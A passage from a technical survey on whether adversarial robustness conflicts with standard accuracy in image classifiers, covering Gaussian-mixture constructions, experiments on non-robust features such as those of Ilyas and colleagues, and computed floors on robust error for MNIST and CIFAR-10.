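Images with different labels are at least √2 apart, so a rule that assigns each input to the nearest class stays correct under perturbations of size up to about 0.7. A linear classifier loses 25 points of standard accuracy when it is made robust, even though the distribution allows a single classifier to be both accurate and robust.

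The restriction can also be on computing time, as in Nakkiran's second construction, where the input contains a weak signal of the label and a code for the label that is slow to decode. If the adversary erases the weak signal or replaces it with the signal for the other label, only the code still identifies the true label. A fast classifier with no standard error cannot decode it, so when the signal is replaced, the classifier follows the false signal on nearly every input. Its robust error is therefore close to 100%, compared with about 50% for a constant classifier. Fast classifiers thus face a conflict between accuracy and robustness that slower ones do not. Nakkiran suggests that a more realistic version could use a code that neural networks of a given size cannot decode.

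### Robustness to most perturbations

Another way to weaken the conflict is to change what counts as a robust error. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw the perturbation δ at random, for example uniformly from the perturbation set. They count an input as lost only if

Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ

where ρ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.01, a classifier must give the right answer for at least 99% of perturbations. The definition also has a chapter in Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024).

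Robey and colleagues report that in high-dimensional settings, classifiers that are optimal under this definition have the same standard accuracy as the Bayes classifier. The two Gaussian classes of unequal frequency show how this can happen. Only movement along the line between the two centres affects a threshold classifier. An L2 adversary puts the whole radius ε into that direction, but a random perturbation in d dimensions typically moves only about ε/√d along it. For a threshold classifier, the new definition is therefore equivalent to ordinary robustness with a much smaller radius, about

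ε · z/√d

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. With centres at distance 1 from the origin, a 20% minority, ε = 0.5 and d = 1,000:

| Perturbations that may fail | Effective radius | Loss of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.48 points |
| One in a billion | 0.095 | 0.04 points |
| One in a hundred | 0.037 | 0.005 points |

Ignoring one perturbation in a billion removes almost all of the loss, but an adversary would choose those rare perturbations. The best threshold under the new definition is close to the Bayes threshold, and with that threshold an adversary with radius 0.5 can cause errors on nearly 21% of inputs, compared with 18.6% for the optimal robust classifier. Robustness to most perturbations is a reasonable goal against random noise, but it offers little protection against an adversary.

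The effect also depends on having many dimensions. When labels alternate in intervals of width ε on a line, half of all perturbations of size up to ε from any point lead to the wrong label. For every tolerance below one half, the Bayes classifier therefore still fails on all inputs and the constant classifier on half of them, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness remains.

### The constructions compared

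Here "conflict" has its usual meaning, with robustness required against every allowed perturbation:

| Construction | Assumption that matters | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues: weak features | The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and an L-infinity adversary can reverse all the weak ones | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues: alternating labels | Intervals are narrower than four times the radius | Yes, but not with wider intervals |
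| Dobriban and colleagues: two Gaussian classes, L2 | One class is more frequent | Yes, but not with equal frequencies |
| Dobriban and colleagues: three Gaussian classes on a line | The adversary can attack the middle class from both sides | Yes, if the radius is large enough, even with equal frequencies |
| Bhagoji and colleagues: Gaussian classes, L-infinity | Informative features have means of different sizes | Yes, but not with equal means and independent noise |
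| Bhagoji and colleagues: Gaussian classes, L2 | The line between the centres is not a principal axis of the noise | Yes |
| Gaussian classes with the same centre | One class has much less noise than the other | Yes |
| One Gaussian cloud divided at its centre | Inputs are most common at the boundary | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues: separated classes | Class separation exceeds twice the radius | No |
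| Javanmard and Mehrabi: hidden variables | Every hidden variable has a large effect on the input, relative to the radius | Shrinks towards none |
| Min and Vidal: perpendicular clusters | Noise between centres is small, and the L2 radius is below √2/2 | Almost none |
| Nakkiran: coordinates equal to +1 or −1 | The classifier must be linear | Only under this restriction |
| Nakkiran: label in a code | The classifier must be fast | Only under this restriction |
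| Fawzi and colleagues: vertical and horizontal lines | The classifier must be linear | Only under this restriction |

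## Whether natural images contain useful features that are easily perturbed

In the weak-feature model and in the Gaussian mixtures where an L-infinity adversary can cancel the weaker features, robustness lowers accuracy because a robust classifier has to give up features that predict the label but are easily perturbed. These models are relevant to photographs only if photographs have such non-robust features. Researchers have looked for them in single pixels, in weighted sums of pixels and in the perturbations that fool trained networks.

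### Pixels in handwritten digits

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7 in MNIST images, which have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The L-infinity radius ε was 0.2. They measured a pixel's usefulness by its correlation with the label, defined as the absolute value of the average of y·xᵢ. The weights matched their rule of thumb that a feature helps a robust linear classifier only if this correlation is at least about ε. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with very little correlation, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a threshold set by the adversary's strength. The ordinary classifier's absolute weights summed to 41.08, so an adversary could move its score by 0.2 × 41.08, or about 8.2. Because the score is the logarithm of the odds, this shift changes the odds by a factor of about 3,700.

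On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from below 15% to 76.05%. (For test images, the paper's table gives the adversarially trained classifier a higher robust accuracy than standard accuracy. That is impossible, so those test figures are unusable.)

Tsipras and colleagues then ranked the pixels by correlation and trained ordinary classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the weak-feature model predicts. Ordinary training on only a few strong pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training. Adversarial training had therefore not found the most robust linear classifier, so the accuracy it loses is not a reliable measure of how much accuracy must be given up for robustness.

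Some of the weak correlations may also be accidental. With about 12,000 training images of the two digits, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.01, and an ordinary classifier will use it.

A larger reservation is that these classifiers were linear. Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks to recognise all ten digits, which includes telling 5 from 7. At the same radius of 0.2, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.99% and gave a robust accuracy of 92.86%. MNIST does contain useful pixels that are easy to perturb, but a nonlinear classifier can be almost as accurate while relying little on them.

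### Weighted sums of pixels in photographs

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for non-robust features in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. He considered weighted sums a·x, centred at zero and scaled to have variance 1. The correlation of such a feature with the label under attack is

correlation without an attack − ε‖a‖\* / (standard deviation of a·x)

where ‖a‖\* is the dual norm, as in the Gaussian mixtures. A direction is easy to attack if the images vary little along it.

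Goh measured how useful the principal directions of the images, which are uncorrelated with each other, are and how robust they are to an L2 adversary. Directions that capture fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others, and no single direction was clearly useful and non-robust. But the sum of all the directions below a chosen level of robustness, with signs that matched the label, was useful and non-robust. The features in the weak-feature model are likewise nearly useless separately but informative together.

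He also found that a feature can count as useful and non-robust for an uninteresting reason. Suppose a robust feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and an unrelated feature has no correlation with it but varies so little that the adversary can move it by ten standard deviations. Scale both to variance 1 and add them with weights 0.9 and 0.436, so that the mixture also has variance 1. The mixture has a correlation of 0.72 with the label, but the adversary can move it by at least 4.36. It is therefore useful and non-robust, although all its information about the label comes from the robust feature. A classifier can drop the unrelated feature without losing accuracy, so a mixture like this does not create a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

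### Training on relabelled images

The best-known test avoids having to name the features at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built new training sets as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
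4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.

The L2 radius for CIFAR-10 was 0.5. If the perturbation is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, each one changes by about 2.3/255. A person sees no difference, so a picture of a dog with the new label "cat" looks mislabelled.

They chose the target classes in two ways. In one training set, each image got a random target. In the other, every class got the label of the next class, so that all images of one kind had the same wrong label. They then trained new networks on these sets, again in the ordinary way, and tested them on unmodified images with the correct labels. They repeated the test on Restricted ImageNet, which consists of nine groups of animal photographs from a larger collection:

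| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, label of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random on CIFAR-10 gives 10%. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge, since 118 of its 203 underlying classes are dogs. The networks trained on relabelled images also reached 55% accuracy with random labels and 44% with shifted ones on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so the results probably do not depend on peculiarities of the original test images.

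The shifted labels provide the stronger evidence. Every image in that set is labeled as the class after the one it visibly shows, so a network that learned from the visible content would label test images the same way. The new network did this on only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images and gave the correct class on 43.7%. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the correct class in ordinary photographs.

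Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with an adversarially trained network in step 1. Small perturbations seldom change such a network's prediction, so they should add few useful features of the target class. This time, the new network gave the correct class on 5.8% of test images and the next class on 65.5%, as one would expect if it had learned mainly from the visible content.

### Other explanations for the relabelling results

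With random labels, the new network could still have learned from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but if the perturbation always moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, a correlation of 0.1 appears. A network can learn the feature from this weak correlation and then use it to classify unmodified images, where its value is still 1 or −1.

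Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A new linear classifier that used only those features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly labelled set. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, not the 88% that Goh uses for comparison, which is the Restricted ImageNet result. The 23.5% is a lower bound on what robust features can contribute, because nonlinear robust features might do better.

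After training on the shifted labels, the same method gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. In the cat and dog example, the robust feature's correlation with the shifted label starts at −1, and the perturbation can only weaken it to −0.9, so any classifier that learns from the feature will get the classes wrong. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in this version of the experiment.

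Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new network merely copies the first one through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the results also hold when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be recovering the first one's weights. They argue that if it copies the features the first network uses, this supports their conclusion. That seems right, because copying features that did not predict the labels of new photographs would not produce 43.7% accuracy on them.

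### Adversarial examples without useful features

Some adversarial perturbations contain nothing that helps with classification. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still give the correct class. With an L2 radius of 2.5, his perturbations fooled the original network 99.3% of the time and a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Perturbations made by the usual method fooled the original network 99.9% of the time and a newly trained one 82.5% of the time.

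He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels on CIFAR-10:

| Perturbations | Gives the correct class | Gives the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Usual method, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned almost only from the visible content. Even with the usual L-infinity perturbations, it predicted the next class more often than the correct one. The greater reliance on non-robust features in the original experiment therefore depends on the set-up.

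Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant to claim only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial examples. They also noted that, in the original paper, network architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool with perturbations made for another network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern, since they do not transfer to other networks, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that directly use non-robust features from those that do not, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

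A trained network can thus be fragile even if its task involves no non-robust features. Nakkiran's example consists of images that are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel and a wrong label on 10% of them. Black and white pixel values differ by 2, and a linear classifier can tell the two kinds of image apart under L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. But when a network was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, perturbations of radius 0.01 changed its answer on almost all test images. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. Robustness and accuracy don't conflict on this distribution at those radii, so the fragility came entirely from fitting the noise.

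Nakkiran also objects that every distribution has non-robust features under the original paper's definition. If a robust feature's values are changed only at points where no natural image occurs, the new feature agrees with the old one on every natural image. But a perturbation can reach the changed points, so the new feature counts as useful and non-robust. A designer could replace it with the original feature without losing accuracy, so the definition is too broad to identify a conflict between robustness and accuracy. The relabelling experiment is more informative, because a pattern that never occurs in natural images could not help a network to classify them.

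### Whether other ways of learning find the same features

Ilyas and colleagues also built CIFAR-10 training sets that keep the original labels. For each image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until a trained network's internal description of it matched that of the original. If the trained network is robust, the result should contain mainly features that a robust network uses. If it is an ordinary network, the result should contain mainly non-robust ones. New networks gave these results on unmodified test images, with robust accuracy measured in L2 norm:

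| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

All of these networks learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether methods that learn without labels could use the same images. They built similar "robust" and "non-robust" sets and tried three such methods. One learns to recognise altered copies of the same image, another fills in hidden parts of an image, and the third removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each method had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with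 natural images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios across the four kinds of training was 0.791 for robust images and 0.307 for non-robust ones, though non-robust images still worked well for training with labels. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are not truly useful and compared them to shortcuts that work for only one kind of training. They also found that adversarial examples transfer well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between different kinds of training.

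Whether accuracy and robustness conflict does not depend on which methods can find a feature, because the Bayes classifier uses all the information in an image, however hard it is to learn. In the weak-feature model, a method without labels could miss exactly the features that cause a conflict. With η = 0.03, predicting one hidden weak feature from all the others reduces the average squared error by only about 0.09%. Learning from these features therefore barely helps a method that fills in hidden values, even though their average identifies the label 99.87% of the time.

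Li and colleagues also cite a network trained in the ordinary way on robust images. At an L-infinity radius of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 14.35% under a common attack and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. When they compared different kinds of training, robust accuracy fell as low as 0.23%. They question whether real datasets contain any robust features that work across methods. Their results show that copying a robust network's features into a dataset transfers only part of its robustness, but not that photographs lack robust features, since adversarially trained networks are far more robust than these networks.

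*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports useful non-robust features in medical images, adding to the evidence from everyday photographs.

### Why useful non-robust features do not prove a conflict

In the weak-feature model, robustness and accuracy conflict only if some useful features are non-robust. But such features can exist without a conflict, because the robust features might determine the label by themselves.

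The relabelling experiment cannot tell these cases apart. Apply its random-label version to the weak-feature model, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. When the new label differs from the original one, the perturbation shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the new label. The weak features then have the distribution that belongs to the new label, while the strong feature is unrelated to it. With enough data, a new classifier learns to follow the average of the weak features, whatever the reliability p of the strong feature:

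| | p = 0.95 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on relabelled data | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| Best standard accuracy | 99.95% | 100% |
| Standard accuracy of the optimal robust classifier | 95% | 100% |

The relabelling result is the same in both columns, but robustness conflicts with accuracy only in the distribution with p = 0.95. To prove such a conflict, an experiment would have to show that non-robust features predict the label in cases that the robust features leave uncertain. The networks trained on relabelled photographs show only that non-robust features on their own predict the label.

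Ilyas and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe two classes in the plane that ordinary training separates perfectly but not robustly, because it uses a non-robust feature. Adversarial training ignores that feature and finds a boundary with no standard or robust error. In such a case, an ordinary network is fragile because of the non-robust feature, but removing that feature does not reduce accuracy.

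Non-robust features can also be wrong. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks. Such images can exist even when robustness and accuracy conflict. In the weak-feature model with p = 0.95, the strong feature is right and the average of the weak ones wrong on about 0.13% of inputs, while the reverse happens on about 5%. Whether there is a conflict depends on how often each kind of feature is right while the other is wrong, so finding some images where one kind does better does not settle the question.

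Unequal class frequencies can cause a conflict between robustness and accuracy without any non-robust features, but they cannot explain the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 images of each class. Classes that are equally common overall can still be unequally common among similar inputs. In the weak-feature model, for example, inputs with the same strong feature are split 95 to 5 between the two classes. Photographs with similar robust features could be split just as unequally between two classes.

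Tsipras and colleagues give one indirect reason to think that robust features leave some labels uncertain. On certain benchmarks, people are less accurate than trained networks, possibly because the networks use features that people do not notice. But people also make mistakes because they are inattentive or do not know the categories well, so their errors do not show that the robust features in those images were not enough to determine the labels.

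## How small the robust error could be on natural images

Several groups have tried to estimate the errors on photographs directly, because finding non-robust features in them does not settle whether accuracy and robustness conflict there. On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reached a standard accuracy of about 94% and a robust accuracy of about 74%. The older network of Tsipras and colleagues reached 80% and 42% on the same test. Networks trained only for standard accuracy can exceed 99% standard accuracy.

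The newer robust network has both higher standard accuracy and lower robust error, so the older network's errors were avoidable on this distribution. A gap of about five points in standard accuracy and a robust error of 26% are still unexplained.

A floor on robust error is a level no classifier can get below. As the balanced Gaussian classes showed, a floor can exist without a conflict between robustness and accuracy. Dohmatob warns against confusing the smallest possible robust error with the robust error of the Bayes classifier. His example is two equally frequent normal classes on a line with the same variance. These two errors differ there only when the adversary can move an input more than half the distance between the centres. With centres at 1 and −1 and a perturbation radius of 1.5, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 69%, while a constant classifier has 50%.

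A trained network puts an upper limit on the floor, because the smallest possible robust error cannot exceed the network's own. By the inequality given earlier, the accuracy lost to robustness is also at most 26 percentage points at 8/255, if the 74% figure is right. Robust accuracy measured with an attack can only be too high, since a better attack might find more errors, so this limit is not proven. The limit is also loose. To tighten it, or to show that a floor exists at all, we need to know how close photographs of different classes come to each other.

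### Pairing images from different classes

Bhagoji and colleagues applied their transport formula to real images by treating a dataset as the whole distribution. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and computed the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other. Two images conflict if they are at most 2ε apart. The earlier matching algorithm gives the smallest robust error on these images.

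They used the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, and the classes with the same numbers in CIFAR-10 (cats and horses) and in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. For L-infinity perturbations, the lower bound on robust error was zero except at a radius of 0.5, half the brightness range, where an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The zeros arise because two separately taken photographs almost never match closely enough to conflict. At a radius of 8/255, a cat image and a horse image conflict only if none of their 3,072 pixel values differs by more than 16/255.

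For L2 perturbations, the minimum robust error did rise above zero, and Bhagoji and colleagues compared it with the error of networks trained adversarially on the same images. Adversarial training stopped working at radii above 3.8 on MNIST and above 1.5 on CIFAR-10, even though an adversary needs a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to force every classifier down to guessing. Judged by the distances between training images, cats and horses are easier to separate robustly than 3s and 7s, so those distances do not capture what makes CIFAR-10 harder for networks.

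### More than two classes

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation to any number of classes. With three or more classes, considering only pairs of images is not enough, because an adversary may be able to move three images from three classes to the same point.

Suppose three such images are equally likely. If all three can be perturbed to a common point, no classifier can be robustly right more than a third of the time. If each pair can reach a common point but all three together cannot, a randomized classifier can be right half the time on each image by choosing between the two labels with equal probability wherever a pair overlaps. (The published formulas for this example give these accuracies but call them losses.) A deterministic classifier can still be robustly right on only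 one of the three images. With two classes, randomness gives no such advantage.

Dai and colleagues assign each image in a dataset a probability of being classified correctly under attack. When images from different classes can all be perturbed to the same point, their probabilities may add up to at most 1. Maximizing the average probability under these constraints is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, and its solution gives the exact minimum robust error for the dataset.

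With ten classes, there are too many groups to include them all. Dai and colleagues therefore used groups of up to two, three or four images to calculate a lower limit on the minimum robust error, and found an upper limit by another method. At small radii the two limits were nearly equal, and the larger groups made little difference. At an L2 radius of 3, they found about three million groups of three and ten million groups of four in CIFAR-10, but including them did not change the lower limit.

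Dai and colleagues reported that the lowest possible robust error on the CIFAR-10 training images was zero at L2 radii of 1 and 2. They studied only L2 perturbations, but their result at radius 2 also covers the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255. A perturbation that changes every channel of every pixel by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, so an L2 adversary with radius 2 can make any perturbation that the L-infinity adversary can. Some classifier therefore makes no robust errors on these images at 8/255, or almost none if the reported zero is rounded.

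Trained networks were far from this floor. On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), the robust error of a network trained with TRADES did not fall much below 60% at a radius where the floor was close to zero, while always giving the same answer has an error of 67%. Among networks with proven robustness, the lowest error on CIFAR-10 was 60% at radius 1 and 80% at radius 2.

Training does not seem to have failed because of the images that even the optimal classifier could not fully protect. When Dai and colleagues left these images out of training on CIFAR-10 at radius 3, the network's robust error, measured on all the training images, was 64%, compared with 57% when they were included. Larger networks helped only at radius 1.

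A classifier can reach the lowest possible robust error on the dataset by memorizing the training images and giving every point near one of them that image's label. This rule is little help in labeling photographs outside the training set, so reaching that minimum does not show that a classifier with no robust errors on new photographs is achievable.

### Why a sample can hide overlap

The minimum robust error computed from a random sample is, on average, no higher than the true minimum, and usually lower. Any fixed classifier's robust error on a sample averages out to its true robust error, but the calculation uses whichever classifier has the lowest robust error on each sample.

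In high dimensions, the floor computed from a sample can be zero even when the true floor is high. For example, two equally frequent normal classes with 3,072 features, unit noise and centres 4 apart have a true floor of 30.9% against an L2 adversary with radius 1.5. In a sample of 2,000 inputs from each class, even the closest two inputs with different labels will be more than 70 apart, and they would have to be within 3 of each other to conflict. The computed floor is therefore zero, and no feasible amount of extra data would change it.

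The method works much better in two dimensions, because 1,000 points per class are dense enough in the relevant part of the plane to show where the classes overlap. Dai and colleagues drew that many points from each of three normally distributed classes, with centres at a distance of 3 from the origin. The computed floor matched the error of the natural three-way classifier up to a radius of 2.5 when the variance was 0.05, and up to 2.3 when it was 0.5.

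Their results for MNIST show the underestimate on real images. They computed the floor for the digits 1, 4 and 7, using either the first 1,000 training images of each digit or all of them, roughly 6,000 each:

| L2 radius | Floor, 1,000 images per digit | Floor, all training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% |
| 3 | 8.77% | 10.98% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% |

With more images the floor rises at every radius, and at radius 2 it more than doubles. Nothing in the table suggests that it has stopped rising at 6,000 images per digit. (The same paper gives a floor of zero for all ten digits at radius 2, which must be a rounded figure, since these three digits alone force a few errors.)

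A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a result of zero. A calculated floor of 11% on a large sample is good evidence that the true floor is at least about that high, but a calculated floor of zero is compatible with almost any true floor. These calculations give zero for photographs at the radii that people use.

The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images have the same limitation. In the L-infinity norm, the closest two training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in CIFAR-10 and about 0.74 apart in MNIST. The separation theorem requires more than 0.063 for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and more than 0.2 for MNIST at a radius of 0.1, so both training sets easily meet the requirement. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on such images. But a distance of 0.21 in this norm means only that at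 least one of 3,072 pixel values differs by that much, and the high-dimensional Gaussian classes would also meet this kind of requirement.

### A floor on a dataset without a loss of accuracy

A positive computed lower bound on robust error does not imply that robustness reduces accuracy, because on a finite set of images the bound and any loss of accuracy depend on different distances.

If two images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, no classifier can be robust on both, and such pairs determine the minimum robust error. A classifier that is robust on a deer but not on a nearby bird can still label the unmodified bird correctly, unless the bird is within ε of the deer. Robustness therefore reduces standard accuracy only if some images with different labels are within ε of each other.

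On CIFAR-10, the floor on robust error is zero at an L2 radius of 2, which means that the training set has practically no pairs of images from different classes within 4 of each other. At radius 3, the floor is above zero because many images are within 6 of an image from another class, and a classifier can't be robust on both. But almost no images, if any, are within 3 of an image from another class, so a classifier can have the smallest possible robust error on this dataset and still label practically every unmodified image correctly.

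The classifier does this by making an exception at a single point, the exact location of the unprotected bird. A new photograph never falls exactly on such a point, so the exception doesn't help outside the dataset. If the population is continuous, whole regions around the bird matter, and they could contain a conflict that is absent from the dataset. The calculation therefore cannot detect a conflict at these radii even if the population has one.

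Dai and colleagues also report, for each class, the average L2 distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in another class. It ranges from 4.33 (for ones) to 7.07 (for zeros) in MNIST, and from 8.22 (for deer) to 10.91 (for trucks) in CIFAR-10. Perturbing a typical CIFAR-10 image and its nearest neighbour in another class can therefore produce the same image only if the radius is at least half that distance, which is four or more. Experiments on CIFAR-10 usually use an L2 radius of 0.5 or 1.

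The pairs of classes that compete most in MNIST are 4 and 9, and 7 and 9, which people also confuse. In CIFAR-10 at radius 4, they are birds and deer, followed by birds and frogs and by deer and frogs. Few people would mix up a bird and a deer. Such images may be close because both have smooth backgrounds of similar colours, in which case the distance between them is weak evidence of whether their labels are uncertain.

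### Limits derived from uncertain labels

Another reason the robust error on photographs may have a floor is that some photographs do not determine their label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If a camera loses the information that would distinguish the two, even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes. Zhang and Sun ask how much robustness this uncertainty allows.

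Their argument replaces the adversary with random noise. If a classifier is right about every point within ε of an input, it is also right when noise moves the input to a random point within ε. So

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy on noisy inputs ≤ 1 − Bayes error of the noisy distribution

Adding the noise is a convolution, which blurs each class into its surroundings and usually makes the classes overlap more. The inequality holds for every classifier, but it can be weak, because an adversary does more damage than noise. Take the balanced normal classes from the first section, on a line with centres at 2 and −2 and a radius of 1.5:

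| | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 2.3% |
| Uniform random noise | 6.6% |
| Adversary | 30.9% |

Blurring sets a floor on the robust error, but robustness conflicts with accuracy only if the best classifier changes. In the table, noise nearly triples the Bayes error and the adversary raises the error much further, yet a threshold at zero is the best classifier in all three rows. The higher Bayes error of the blurred distribution therefore does not support Zhang and Sun's conclusion that accuracy "inevitably decreases in the pursuit of robustness".

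Zhang and Sun then account for the boundaries between classes and conclude that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which it has been proven that no allowed perturbation can cause an error. They compare this limit with the best certified results, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, both measured at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

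Other results are evidence against the 67.49% limit, even though 62.84% is close to it. A limit that comes from the distribution applies to all classifiers, certified or not. In the experiments in the first section, a network from 2018 had a measured robust accuracy of 69.92% at 2/255. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues has about 74% at 8/255, and its robust accuracy at 2/255 can only be higher. Both figures come from attacks, so they may be somewhat too high. But for the limit to be right, the attacks would have to miss a large share of the errors on a much easier task than the one researchers normally test them on.

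The likely weak point is the estimate of the Bayes error. Each photograph in CIFAR-10 occurs once, with one label, so we cannot measure directly how often the same image would get another label. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that the Bayes error has to be estimated from the available data, and they cite approximations and upper and lower bounds from earlier work. Only a lower bound on the Bayes error can safely be used to set a minimum error for all classifiers. The error of a trained classifier, for instance, is at least the Bayes error, so using it as an estimate would set that minimum too high.

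Random changes of up to 2/255 in a photograph are invisible, so it would also be surprising if they removed enough information to make a third of the labels impossible to recover. If the true floor at this radius is anywhere near 32.5%, it must come mainly from an adversary's ability to choose the perturbation.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers the weaker goal of resisting most perturbations rather than all. It shows that the error is at least the Bayes error for ordinary robustness at a much smaller radius. This agrees with the earlier Gaussian example of Robey's definition, in which ignoring a few perturbations had the same effect as reducing the adversary's radius. As before, the lower bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the Bayes error.

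### Attacked images whose label no longer fits

People can sometimes judge whether an attack has changed what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that had been attacked and had fooled their best network. People found that some of the images no longer matched their original labels. The researchers estimate that people, too, would reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked images, and they attribute this to attacks that produce such mismatches.

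The network fails on about 26 of every 100 attacked images. If people recognize 90 of the 100, including all 74 that the network classifies correctly, they misread about 10 of the 26. Some of those might be hard to recognize even without an attack, since the images are only 32 pixels wide. Measuring the attack's effect therefore requires subtracting the mistakes people make on the unmodified images.

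These images show a problem with using one radius for a whole dataset. A clear picture of a truck may still show a truck after any change of 8/255, while a blurred deer in front of trees may become a horse after slight changes to its outline. At a radius of 8/255, robust accuracy requires the answer "deer" for both the original and the altered picture. A radius small enough for the blurred deer would be too weak a test of the classifier on the truck. Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, which ignores perturbations that change the true label, the altered deer would not count against the classifier.

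The human judgments behind the 90% figure don't establish that robust error must be at least 10%. A classifier has to fail on the altered deer only if some real photograph of a horse lies within 8/255 of the same altered image. Otherwise, it can answer "deer" there without raising its robust error, however much the image looks like a horse. A classifier built to face an adversary can take the tampering into account, while people judge the picture as if it were unaltered.

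Even when small perturbations can turn a deer image and a horse image into the same image, a classifier has to get only one of them wrong. With two classes, if 10% of all images could each be confused in this way with an image of the other class, a classifier could be robust on all such images from one class and err on those from the class with fewer of them. The lowest possible robust error would then be at most 5%.

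The comparison may also overstate how robust people are. Robust accuracy is measured under the worst perturbations for a given classifier, and these attacks targeted the network. Perturbations designed against human vision might mislead people more often. The 90% therefore does not measure human robustness or set a limit on what a classifier could do.

The test gives evidence that some pictures lie close to a real change of meaning at 8/255, which the distances between training images did not show. This makes it plausible that the lowest possible robust error is above zero. If it were 10% and the Bayes error were 0.5%, a classifier that achieved it would lose at most 9.5 points of standard accuracy relative to the Bayes classifier, and might lose none.

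### Gaussian classes inside a pretrained network

The exact results for Gaussian mixtures would be more useful if photographs could be turned into such mixtures. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, attempt this with an encoder, a network that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers called its latent representation. They take an encoder that others trained to resist adversarial changes, leave it unaltered, and train extra layers on top of it so that the outputs for each class are close to normally distributed.

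Their classifier fits a normal distribution to each class in the latent space and picks the class with the highest score:

score = −(distance to the centre)² − log det Σ + 2 log π

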